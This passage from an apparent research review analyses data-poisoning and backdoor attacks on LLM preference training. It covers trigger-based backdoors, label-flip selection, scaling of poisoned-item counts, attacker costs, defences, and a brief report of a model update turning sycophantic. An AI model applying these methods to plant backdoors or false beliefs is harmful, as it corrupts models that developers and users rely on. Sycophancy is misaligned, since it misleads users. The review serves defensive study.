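Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the stages separately on newer models in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* and got a different result. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even at 5%. The attack succeeded on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters when the researchers also poisoned 2% (90) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The combined attack failed on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

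Those 90 examples alone were not enough either. They produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time right after fine-tuning, but clean preference training then suppressed it almost completely. The fine-tuning examples probably teach the language model to write harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then reinforces those answers. An annotator who only compares answers can supply both the fine-tuning examples and the poisoned comparisons if the developer reuses the preferred answers for fine-tuning.

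### Attackers who write answers or see the whole dataset

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who has more power than an annotator because they also write the answers being compared, then add the finished comparisons to a public dataset. The attack used no trigger and aimed to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a favourable or unfavourable tone. The researchers added 2,000 comparisons to about 44,000 from Anthropic's data (4.6%), and 3,500 to about 349,000 drawn from votes on Reddit (1%).

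They used a simpler method called best-of-N instead of PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model is trained on the chosen answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. An attack counted as successful if the share of top-ranked answers that mentioned the name in the intended tone grew and reached at least 10%. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On Anthropic's data, the share for favourable mentions reached at least 95% for each of the six names, which ordinary users would surely notice.

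The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the fine-tuning data in the Reddit attack. That dataset has about nine comparisons per prompt, but only one answer per prompt went into fine-tuning, so the attacker's answers made up 5.1% of the fine-tuning data. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. This fits the explanation above, since best-of-N can select only from answers the language model generates.

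RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison*, changes only labels. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators can usually adjust only the rankings, and that odd words like "SUDO" would be easy to spot. They aimed to make a model's answers longer, which costs money because providers charge by the token. They flipped 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,500, in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons.

To choose which labels to flip, the researchers listed every pair in which people had preferred the shorter answer. They kept the pairs whose two answers got similar scores from a clean reward model, then chose those with the largest difference in length. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model for 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the researchers flipped eligible labels at random. The chosen flips raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random flips raised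 it to 13.7%.

Flipping close calls also makes the attack harder for a human checker to spot, because an honest person might well have given the same labels. In another version, the trigger was a question beginning with "How", so an auditor would have no strange word to search for. The poisoned model gave longer answers to 70% of such questions and 54% of other prompts. But RankPoison requires seeing the entire dataset, so a dishonest employee or data supplier could use it far more easily than an annotator who sees one comparison at a time.

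### Poisoning DPO

In DPO, poisoned labels act directly on the language model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the trigger attack on the same 42,537 comparisons. When they chose labels at random, DPO was about as hard to poison as RLHF, and they had to poison 4–5% of the labels. When they chose the labels carefully, poisoning 0.5% was enough for a similar effect on one model.

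They trained a model on the clean data, then flipped the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the honest choice. Flipping a label does the most damage in these clear cases.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 with 212 selected poisoned labels and 3.43 with about 1,700 random ones. When measured with a clean reward model, the selected labels were somewhat less effective, at 2.46 against 3.02. Poisoning 0.5% of the data had a much weaker effect on Mistral 7B, where the attack needed about 1%. Selecting which labels to poison made little difference in Rando and Tramèr's tests with PPO, perhaps because of PPO's extra stage. Methods such as those in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* are designed to reduce the number of flipped labels further.

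An ordinary annotator would struggle to use this method. The 212 most damaging comparisons are spread across the whole dataset, so a group that labels 5% of it would receive only about 11 of them. The most damaging comparisons also differ between models. Llama 2 shared almost none of its top comparisons with the other two models, and Mistral and Google's Gemma shared 22%. An annotator who writes the prompts could try to create damaging comparisons instead of waiting for them, but Pathmanathan and colleagues tested only existing ones.

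Sanderson and colleagues also found DPO easy to poison. Poisoning a random 2% of the labels produced a backdoor that worked every time on their smallest model, and poisoning 1.5% produced one that worked 93% of the time.

A later experiment was much less favourable to the attacker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about poisoned benchmarks, but an appendix covers DPO, using a training process adapted from the earlier benchmark PoisonBench. The trigger was any question about AI, and the intended response was an unrequested negative view of AI. Even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded on only 30% of new prompts for Pythia-2.8B and 7% for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 1% for both models.

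Yet the models had learned the false preferences. After training, they gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. DPO trains on the gap between the probabilities of two answers, and that gap can widen without the preferred answer becoming likely. If training halves the probability of the attacker's answer and cuts the alternative's to a hundredth of its previous value, the ratio between them rises fiftyfold, but the model is less likely than before to write what the attacker wants.

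The experiments differ too much to show which result is typical. Wu and colleagues ran each test once, with a single pass through the data, whereas the attack in Pathmanathan and colleagues' study generally grew stronger with more passes. A broad topic may also be harder to learn as a trigger than a fixed phrase, though the same topic worked almost perfectly when Wu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to poison a tweet sentiment classifier. An attacker who can't rehearse the developer's training process has little way of knowing whether 2% will be plenty or 10% too little.

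### From shares to working hours

Suppose a developer collects 160,800 comparisons, about the number in the full public version of Anthropic's dataset. Labeling five percent of them, or 8,040, would take 402 to 670 hours at three to five minutes each, as in the Arena recheck. That is up to four months of full-time work for one annotator. An annotator who didn't read the answers could finish sooner, but would still have to write the prompts.

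The table assumes that 100 annotators share the work equally, so each supplies 1,608 comparisons. An attacker who wants to avoid detection will label most comparisons honestly, so the last column shows how many annotators the attack needs if each poisons one label in ten.

| Poisoned share | Effect in the experiments | Labels | Hours | Annotators, all labels poisoned | Annotators, one label in ten poisoned |
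|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Reward model damaged | 804 | 40–67 | 1 | 5 |
| 2% | Backdoor through DPO, in Sanderson and colleagues' test | 3,216 | 161–268 | 2 | 20 |
| 5% | Backdoor through RLHF, in Rando and Tramèr's test | 8,040 | 402–670 | 5 | 50 |

The labeling hours cost an insider nothing, because the developer pays for them. At $16 an hour, the annotators would earn between $6,400 and $10,700 for poisoning 5% of the data. But a single annotator here controls only 1% of the labels, so reaching 5% would require recruiting four accomplices among strangers who work from home, which is risky. If the annotators hid the poisoned labels among honest ones, the attacker would need half the workforce. Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the data is probably impractical.

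The figure of 8,040 also rests on the untested assumption that the required share applies to the whole dataset. The experiment poisoned 2,127 labels, which is 5% of the harmlessness data but only 1.3% of all 160,800 comparisons. If a developer assigns a small team to gather the harmlessness data separately, attackers need to dominate only that team. The size of the payroll doesn't limit the number of outside contributors, and Rando and Tramèr warn that the problem may grow if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of chat users.

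If 5% of the items are poisoned, the random-audit rule gives a defender a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them in 60 checks. Those checks take three to five hours, and they reveal the attack only if the checker recognises the poisoned item. Spreading the false labels across more annotators doesn't help the attackers avoid the audit, since the overall share stays the same. If only 0.5% of the items are poisoned, the audit takes 600 checks, or 30 to 50 hours.

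A checker would probably notice that an annotator had preferred a harmful answer after the word "SUDO", especially on seeing the word twice. The comparisons that do most damage to DPO should also be fairly easy to spot, because they are clear cases with the wrong label. Natural triggers are harder to detect because no single word links the poisoned items. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 different angry remarks and selected representative ones as triggers, so that violent requests made in an angry tone would activate the backdoor. The checker can still see that an annotator chose a harmful answer, but honest annotators disagree so often that one odd choice is weak evidence of poisoning.

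### What the defences cost

A developer could have different people write the prompts and judge the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest. If the platform assigns prompts at random, dishonest annotators who make up 5% of the judges will see only about 5% of the prompts in which they planted the trigger. Honest judges will label the rest correctly, and their labels will train the reward model to ignore the trigger. Judges will need extra time to read each item, so the added time grows in proportion to the dataset.

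The attacker can then only flip labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a general attack without a trigger was far harder. Even when the attacker chose carefully which labels to flip, they had to flip 25% of them to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. RankPoison avoids the problem by using a trigger word that honest people already put in their prompts. But Wang and colleagues used it only to make answers longer or fill them with exclamation marks, not to break a model's safety training.

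Another option is to use different data for fine-tuning and for the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated this by having a clean reward model rank the answers of poisoned language models. The reward model chose few of the attacker's answers until they made up the majority. The researchers did not retrain the language model on those choices, so the test covers only part of the process.

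Using separate data for different training stages works only if the attacker can't reach both sources. Splitting one contaminated dataset in half puts the same poisoned share in each half. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean training at a later stage suppressed a backdoor from fine-tuning, while poisoned training at that stage revived it. A clean round of DPO between fine-tuning and RLHF also stopped the revival. But replacing 42,537 comparisons with trusted ones would cost about $43,000 to $425,000, at $1 to $10 each. Fresh prompts for the reinforcement learning stage should be much cheaper, because the reward model supplies the scores instead of human annotators. They would keep the attacker's triggered prompts out of that stage, though Rando and Tramèr did not test this.

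Automatic filters cost little to run, but they throw away honest data. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss, which are those the model fitted worst. This lowered the share of longer answers only from 73% to 65%, and harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. Replacing the discarded comparisons at $1 each would cost at least $16,500.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters that work on image classifiers, and most of them failed. Removing high-loss items missed most of the poison, and clustering the items by gradient did not separate it out. Removing the items with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned labels chosen for their effect on DPO, probably because the model had learned the trigger so well that its loss on those items was low. The same filter missed most of the poisoned labels chosen at random.

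Even in the successful case, filtering leaves too much poison in the data. In a dataset of 42,537 comparisons with 2,127 poisoned, a filter that discards a tenth of the data and catches 60% of the poison removes about 1,280 poisoned comparisons and nearly 3,000 honest ones. The roughly 850 poisoned comparisons that remain make up about 2% of the filtered data, and the attack worked well on the same model with half that share.

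Some developers can avoid preference labels for part of their training by using rules that check whether an answer is correct. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an attacker then has no labels to flip. This works only for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and the attacker may still be able to tamper with the tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in this kind of training is enough to plant a trigger that bypasses a model's safety rules.

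## How many poisoned items an attacker needs as the dataset grows

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed 2,127 poisoned comparisons out of 42,537, or 5%. They used only one dataset size, so their result doesn't show whether an attacker would need 2,127 items again in a dataset a hundred times larger, or 5% again, which would be more than 212,000. To find out, researchers have to vary the number of poisoned items and the number of clean ones separately.

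### A near-constant number in other kinds of training

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text taken largely from the web. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

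The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher the less probable a text is. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

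Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share the attacker needed fell about twentyfold while the number of documents stayed the same.

Model size and dataset size grew together in this comparison, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poison with clean text. To check, the team trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share. In another test, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

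The widest test used supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

However, the extra clean examples in that test were harmless instructions. The number of examples in which the model refused a harmful request always equalled the number of poisoned examples. A larger dataset therefore didn't contain more refusals to counteract the poisoned examples, whereas a larger set of human feedback normally would.

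*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to outside software. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of a small dataset. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution, but it does show that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough.

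In an earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make models treat almost any text containing a chosen name as positive. They trained on roughly 500 examples from each of ten datasets, so 100 was about 2% of the total. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether 100 would be enough in a dataset of a million.

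### Why clean data may not dilute a rare trigger

A backdoor with a rare trigger hardly affects a model's performance on clean data, so training on more clean data gives the model little reason to lose it. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a simple version of this. The paper is about models that classify molecules, but the argument holds for any classifier. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves like a clean model. Then

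error with the backdoor ≤ error without it + P(trigger present and attacker's answer wrong)

where the errors and the probability P all refer to clean data. If the trigger never appears in clean data, the last term is zero, however large the dataset.

A toy reward model shows how this could work with preference labels. Suppose it scores the safe answer above the harmful one by

gap = a + c · t

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and training adjusts a and c. If honest annotators prefer the safe answer 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula sets a at about 1. Honest prompts never contain the trigger, so honest labels have no effect on c. Every poisoned item contains the trigger and favours the harmful answer, which pushes c down. Once c falls below −1, the model prefers harmful answers whenever it sees the trigger.

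Suppose each poisoned item lowers c by 0.01 times the probability that the model still assigns to the safe answer, while the honest data keep a at 1. The attacker then needs about 163 poisoned items, whether the honest annotators supply ten thousand items or ten million.

An attacker who wants harmful answers without a trigger has to reverse the majority of labels. Out of every 100 honest labels, 73 favour the safe answer and 27 the harmful one, so the attacker must add more than 46 labels for every 100 honest ones. That means more than 4,600 labels against 10,000 honest ones, and more than 4.6 million against 10 million.

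Many possible triggers fall between these extremes. If one honest prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase, a dataset of 100,000 items has about ten such prompts, and 163 poisoned items easily outweigh them. A dataset of 100 million items has about 10,000 such prompts, so the attacker needs more than 4,600 poisoned items. As the dataset grows, the number of poisoned items needed stays nearly constant at first, then rises in proportion to the dataset's size.

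Clean data can help the attacker by hiding the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained only on poisoned images of handwritten digits learned to read digits with the trigger as a 7, but also misread 83.5% of trigger-free digits from 0 to 4. Adding clean digits corrected those mistakes and left the backdoor in place. The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned images, regardless of how much clean data the researchers added.

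### What might carry over to preference labels

None of these experiments used preference labels. Souly and colleagues tested pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where a poisoned example contains the text the attacker wants the model to write, whereas a preference label records only that one answer is better than another. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models trained with DPO learned the attacker's preferences but did not become likely to write the attacker's answers.

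The argument about rare triggers should still apply to DPO and to reward models, because it depends only on whether honest items contain the trigger. A fixed number of poisoned items may therefore be enough for both, though the number could be much larger than 250.

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model has to encounter the trigger often enough to learn from the corrupted reward model. Suppose this stage uses 40,000 prompts drawn from the feedback data. If 2,127 of 42,537 items are poisoned, about 2,000 of those prompts contain the trigger. If the dataset is a hundred times larger but still has 2,127 poisoned items, only about 20 do. An attack that corrupts the reward model with a fixed number of items could therefore fail at this stage, unless the developer also uses more prompts or the attacker can add triggered prompts some other way.

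Later training can also remove a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further clean pretraining gradually weakened the language-switching attack, and fine-tuning removed the pretraining backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When the poisoned share of the pretraining data was 0.01% or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end. Developers collect and use preference labels late in training, so a backdoor planted in those labels goes through less clean training afterward.

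### Evidence from preference data

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for a share-based view in *PoisonBench*, which used DPO to test 22 language models. In one attack, they added the sentence "What do you think?" to some prompts and edited the preferred answers to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. They varied the poisoned share of Anthropic's dataset from 0.01% to 5%.

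The logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoned share. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of the name in answers to prompts with the trigger and r is the poisoned share. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The table applies this formula to a dataset of 160,800 comparisons.

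| Poisoned items | Poisoned share | Fitted frequency of "Tesla" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 250 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 1,608 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 4,824 | 3% | 4.5% |
| 8,040 | 5% | 79% |

The straight line fitted well in most of the six cases Fu and colleagues tested, explaining between 71% and 99% of the variation. They concluded that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically, but their formula suggests that 250 poisoned items using this trigger would hardly make the name appear more often than in a clean model.

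The choice of trigger made a large difference. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded about 6% of the time with "What do you think?", 7% with "please", and 97% with "SUDO". Ordinary phrases may work poorly because honest prompts also contain them, which dilutes the attack. But the word "think" succeeded 57% of the time, so how common a trigger is can't be the whole explanation.

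The dataset stayed the same size throughout these experiments, so doubling the poisoned share also doubled the number of poisoned items. The results therefore do not show whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of items.

### Finding a cheaper set of label flips

A large dataset can also help an attacker because it gives them more labels to choose from. Kusaka and colleagues studied how an attacker can produce a given reward model with as few label flips as possible. In their basic setting, a frozen language model turns each answer into d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, so training the reward model only sets the d weights.

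For comparison i, let φ_i be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let p_i be the probability that the label favours the first answer. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means choosing weights w so that

Σ p_i φ_i = Σ P_w(i) φ_i

where P_w(i) is the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer. The labels affect the result only through the sum on the left, which consists of d numbers. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model.

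Someone who already has a working attack can use this to look for a smaller one. If δ_i is the change in p_i, the problem is to minimize Σ|δ_i| while keeping Σ δ_i φ_i the same as in the original attack and every probability between 0 and 1. This problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Standard software can solve it without trying every combination of flips.

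Suppose there is a single feature, and annotators preferred the first answer in three comparisons with feature differences of 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the third label has the same effect as flipping the other two, so the attacker needs one flip instead of two. With thousands of features, a flip rarely has such an exact substitute, but combinations of flips can replace one another, and a dataset with many more comparisons than features offers many such combinations. If there are fewer comparisons than features, and no comparison's feature difference is a linear combination of the others, only the original set of flips gives the required sum.

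Kusaka and colleagues tested this on RankPoison, the attack that makes answers longer, starting with 5% of labels flipped. They used three language models with 3,072 to 5,120 features.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Original flips | Saving | Flips remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,056 | 153 | none | 153 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 3,695 | 8–13% | 3,200–3,390 |
| Anthropic's dataset | 160,800 | 8,040 | 20–30% | 5,600–6,430 |

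The smallest dataset had fewer training comparisons than any model had features. On the other two datasets, the model with the most features gave the smallest saving, as the theory suggests.

Even in the best case, the attacker had to flip about 3.5% of Anthropic's dataset, and the attack that used fewer flips was also weaker there. For Phi-3.5-mini, using 30% fewer flips reduced the average increase in answer length from 55% to 27%. For the two Llama models, the increase shrank by about a fifth. The theory guarantees the same reward model only if the features stay frozen and labels can change by fractions, but in these tests the researchers rounded to whole flips and trained the entire language model with DPO.

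Anthropic's dataset is 2.2 times as large as PKU-SafeRLHF, and the number of remaining flips was 1.7 to 1.9 times as large. The number needed may therefore grow more slowly than the dataset, but the two datasets also differ in content, and the reduced attack lost more strength on the larger one. On Anthropic's dataset it was weaker than the full attack for all three models, while on PKU-SafeRLHF it was weaker only for Phi-3.5-mini, where the increase in length fell from 44% to 40%. An attacker would need to see the whole labelled dataset and know the model's features to find which flips could be left out.

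### What the mathematical bounds say

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds invented comparisons to n honest ones. This attacker has full knowledge of the training setup and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, they proved that the smallest successful attack needs at most

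k ≤ C · (2n + λ) / 0.278

poisoned items, rounded up. Here λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the reward model's weights small, and C depends on the attacker's target, the features and the weights that the honest data would produce. They found a similar bound for DPO, which also grows linearly with n.

This upper bound shows that a number of poisoned items proportional to the dataset's size is enough for an attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites it as showing that an attacker needs that many, but a cleverer attack or an easier target might require far fewer.

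For DPO, Nika and colleagues found that an attacker needs at least B − n poisoned items, where n is the number of honest items and B grows with the distance between the attacker's target and the starting model. This lower bound weakens as honest data accumulate and, as they acknowledge, is uninformative once n exceeds B. It therefore cannot rule out an attack that succeeds on a large dataset with a fixed number of poisoned items.

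The same kind of calculation suggests that whether an attacker needs more poisoned items as the dataset grows depends on the attacker's goal. To hold the model at the target, the poisoned items must cancel the honest data's pull away from it. If honest annotators regularly judge the behaviour in question, each item they add increases that pull, so the number of poisoned items needed grows too. But if the target differs from the honest model only in its response to a trigger that never appears in honest data, the poisoned items only have to counteract the penalty on the weights. The number needed then stays fixed, provided the developer doesn't strengthen the penalty as the dataset grows.

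For label flips, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a more useful lower bound. It considers a simplified form of DPO with fixed features, which the attacker knows. Flipping one label then shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current weights, and that shift is never larger than 2β, where β is the DPO setting that ties the model to its starting version. If g is the gradient of the clean training objective at the attacker's target, the attacker needs

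k ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

flips to reach it exactly. Suppose the honest data oppose the target with an average force per item equal to 1% of the largest possible effect of a flip. The attacker then needs at least 1,000 flips in a dataset of 100,000, and at least 10,000 in a dataset of a million. This suggests that changing a behaviour that honest annotators keep judging is a fixed-share attack, although the study did not vary the size of the dataset to test it.

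The paper's experiments were very small. The researchers chose 7 labels out of 50, or 10 out of 401, and set the target to match the effect of flipping them. They then checked whether their algorithms could find those labels. This setup guaranteed that 7 or 10 flips would be enough to reach the target, so the results don't show that so few flips could achieve anything an attacker would want.

The attack most likely to need only a fixed number of items introduces a new trigger into the data. Crowdworkers and users who write their own prompts can do this, but contractors who only judge comparisons cannot, because they can only flip labels. A contractor would have to find a rare phrase that already occurs in the data, and could flip no more labels than there are prompts containing it.

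### Which goals look fixed-count

| Attacker's goal | Likely pattern | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after a trigger that honest people never write | Fixed-count | Near-constant number in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | That DPO and reward models behave the same way |
| A false claim about an obscure subject | Fixed-count | No test in these studies | That few honest items would contradict it |
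| Behaviour after a common phrase or on a common topic | Fixed-share in large datasets | Weaker attacks with some common phrases, at one dataset size | That honest items containing the phrase dilute the attack |
| A general change, such as longer answers | Fixed-share | Thousands of flips needed, even after removing redundant ones | That opposition from honest data grows with n |

The only direct measurement of a fixed-share attack on human feedback comes from leaderboards, where the number of votes an attacker needs grows linearly with the total. Those votes don't train a model, and both patterns remain predictions for preference training.

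A company that collects a hundred times as much feedback may also get a hundred times as many honest judgments about an obscure subject, such as a small town or a little-known drug. A false claim about that subject that once needed only a few dozen poisoned items would then need more. A meaningless string of characters is safer for the attacker, because honest users are unlikely to start typing it.

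### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train models on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million honest comparisons and add between 100 and 100,000 poisoned ones, roughly tripling the number at each step. Capping the poisoned comparisons at a tenth of the honest ones gives 15 combinations, or 45 training runs if each is run three times. Testing the four goals in the table with both DPO and RLHF would take 360 runs.

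The honest data should keep the same mix of subjects at every size, so the number of honest judgments on harmful requests should grow with the dataset, unlike in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test. The researchers should keep the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data the same, because changing these could alter the effect of each poisoned item. For RLHF, they should test the reward model and the finished language model separately, once with a fixed number of reinforcement learning prompts and once with a number that grows with n.

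For each goal, the researchers would find the smallest k that makes the attack succeed in, say, half of the test prompts, and fit

k ∝ n^α

An α close to 0 would mean a fixed-count attack, and an α close to 1 would mean a fixed-share attack, where the attacker needs a hundred times as many poisoned items for the largest dataset as for the smallest. With an α of 0.5, the attacker would need ten times as many.

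A million human labels would cost at least $1 million at Lambert's prices. AI judges could produce as many labels for less than $10,000, and the researchers could add errors to match the rate at which people disagree. They could then repeat the experiment with human labels at the two smaller dataset sizes, to check that using AI labels had not changed the result.

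## Poisoning a model through ordinary users' ratings

Users of a chat product can introduce the rare phrases and obscure subjects that a fixed-count attack seems to need, but they cannot write the answers, only rate them thumbs up or thumbs down.

### How ratings reach a deployed model

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

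Ratings also help OpenAI decide what to release. Before a launch, it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they use the product. These users liked the sycophantic version, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. A false claim about one obscure subject could go unnoticed for much longer, because it appears only when somebody asks about that subject, whereas sycophancy can appear in any conversation. OpenAI's account does not give the number of ratings or the weight they were given, so outsiders cannot calculate how many dishonest ratings would have had a noticeable effect.

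### What a user can teach a model by rating it

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who has only a user's access. The attacker writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a chosen false one, and upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, and the two smaller models gave it in 47% and 68%. At these rates, an attacker would need about 300 to 470 prompts to collect 200 upvoted false answers.

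Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers cross-checked results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They mainly trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs ratings because it learns from single answers instead of pairs. KTO makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, relative to the starting model. In the standard test, the researchers poisoned 200 of 2,000 training items and took the rest from a public dataset that stood in for honest users.

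To find an upper limit, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data. The attacker could pair a plain question about an invented animal with a false answer and mark that answer as good. The table compares this attack with the user-only attack.

| Attack | False answer in multiple-choice questions | False answer in open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access, invented animal | 97% | 93% |
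| User-only, invented animal | 51–65% (5% before) | No lasting effect |
| User-only, false financial news | 81% (34% before) | No lasting effect |
| User-only, insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| User-only, invented animal, with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The model's general ability hardly changed. On a short test covering many school and university subjects, it scored 63.2% before the direct attack and 62.9% after.

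The multiple-choice results make the user-only attack look stronger than it is. Each question had two options, so random guessing would select the false one half the time. A score of 51% could mean that the model had become unsure of the truth without accepting the false claim. The 65% score, from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to corrupt, is better evidence that the model had learned the claim.

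The attack on factual claims nearly always failed on open questions, the kind real users mostly ask. The model returned to its original answers even after training on datasets of up to 5,000 items with up to 40% poisoned. When the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 items, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The direct attack had reached 93% with 200 poisoned items, probably because its training items contained the plain question. In the user-only attack, the question came with unusual instructions, and the model may have learned to prefer the false answer only when those instructions were present.

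Insecure code was the exception. The attacker trained the model to write code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, which could let someone intercept the traffic. The model could already write such code, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that making an existing behavior more common is easier than overriding what a model has learned.

The paper describes the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but the 11% with DPO is much closer to the original 5% than to the 51% with KTO. The attack's success may therefore depend heavily on the developer's training method, which a user would not normally know.

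### From 200 ratings to a large service

At one minute per prompt and the $16 an hour that the *HREF* crowdworkers earned, 200 poisoned ratings would cost between about $80 and $125 in wages. If a large service trained on 10 million ratings, poisoning 10% of them would take a million ratings and cost roughly $390,000 to $620,000. It would also be hard for the developer to miss one rating in ten pushing the same claim.

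A smaller share of poisoned ratings may be enough to mislead a model. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false answer in 73% of multiple-choice questions. The figure was 81% in their standard test, which used twice as many poisoned ratings and a poisoned share of 10% rather than 1%. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned items, as Souly and colleagues found for other kinds of training.

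However, Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean ratings failed to cancel the attack because they were mostly about other things. On a real service, many people ask about the stock market, and some would downvote a false report of a crash. Users would not push back in this way on claims about an invented animal, but the attack failed on open questions about it. Among a million ratings, 100 poisoned ones would make up only 0.01%, a hundredth of their share in this test.

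If a developer uses ratings the way OpenAI describes, the attack must also survive reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had to. The ratings then affect only one of several signals that score the model's new answers, so the false answer would need a high enough total score.

The developer can also force the attacker to supply more poisoned ratings by training on a random sample of the ratings it collects. If it collects n ratings and trains on t of them, an attacker who supplies k poisoned ratings gets an average of k × t/n into the training data. In the table, we assume that an attack needs 100 poisoned ratings in the training data at every size, and that the developer wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them in a random audit.

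| Ratings collected | Poisoned ratings needed, training on all | Checks, training on all | Poisoned ratings needed, training on 100,000 | Checks, training on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 100 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 100 | 3 million | 100,000 | 3,000 |

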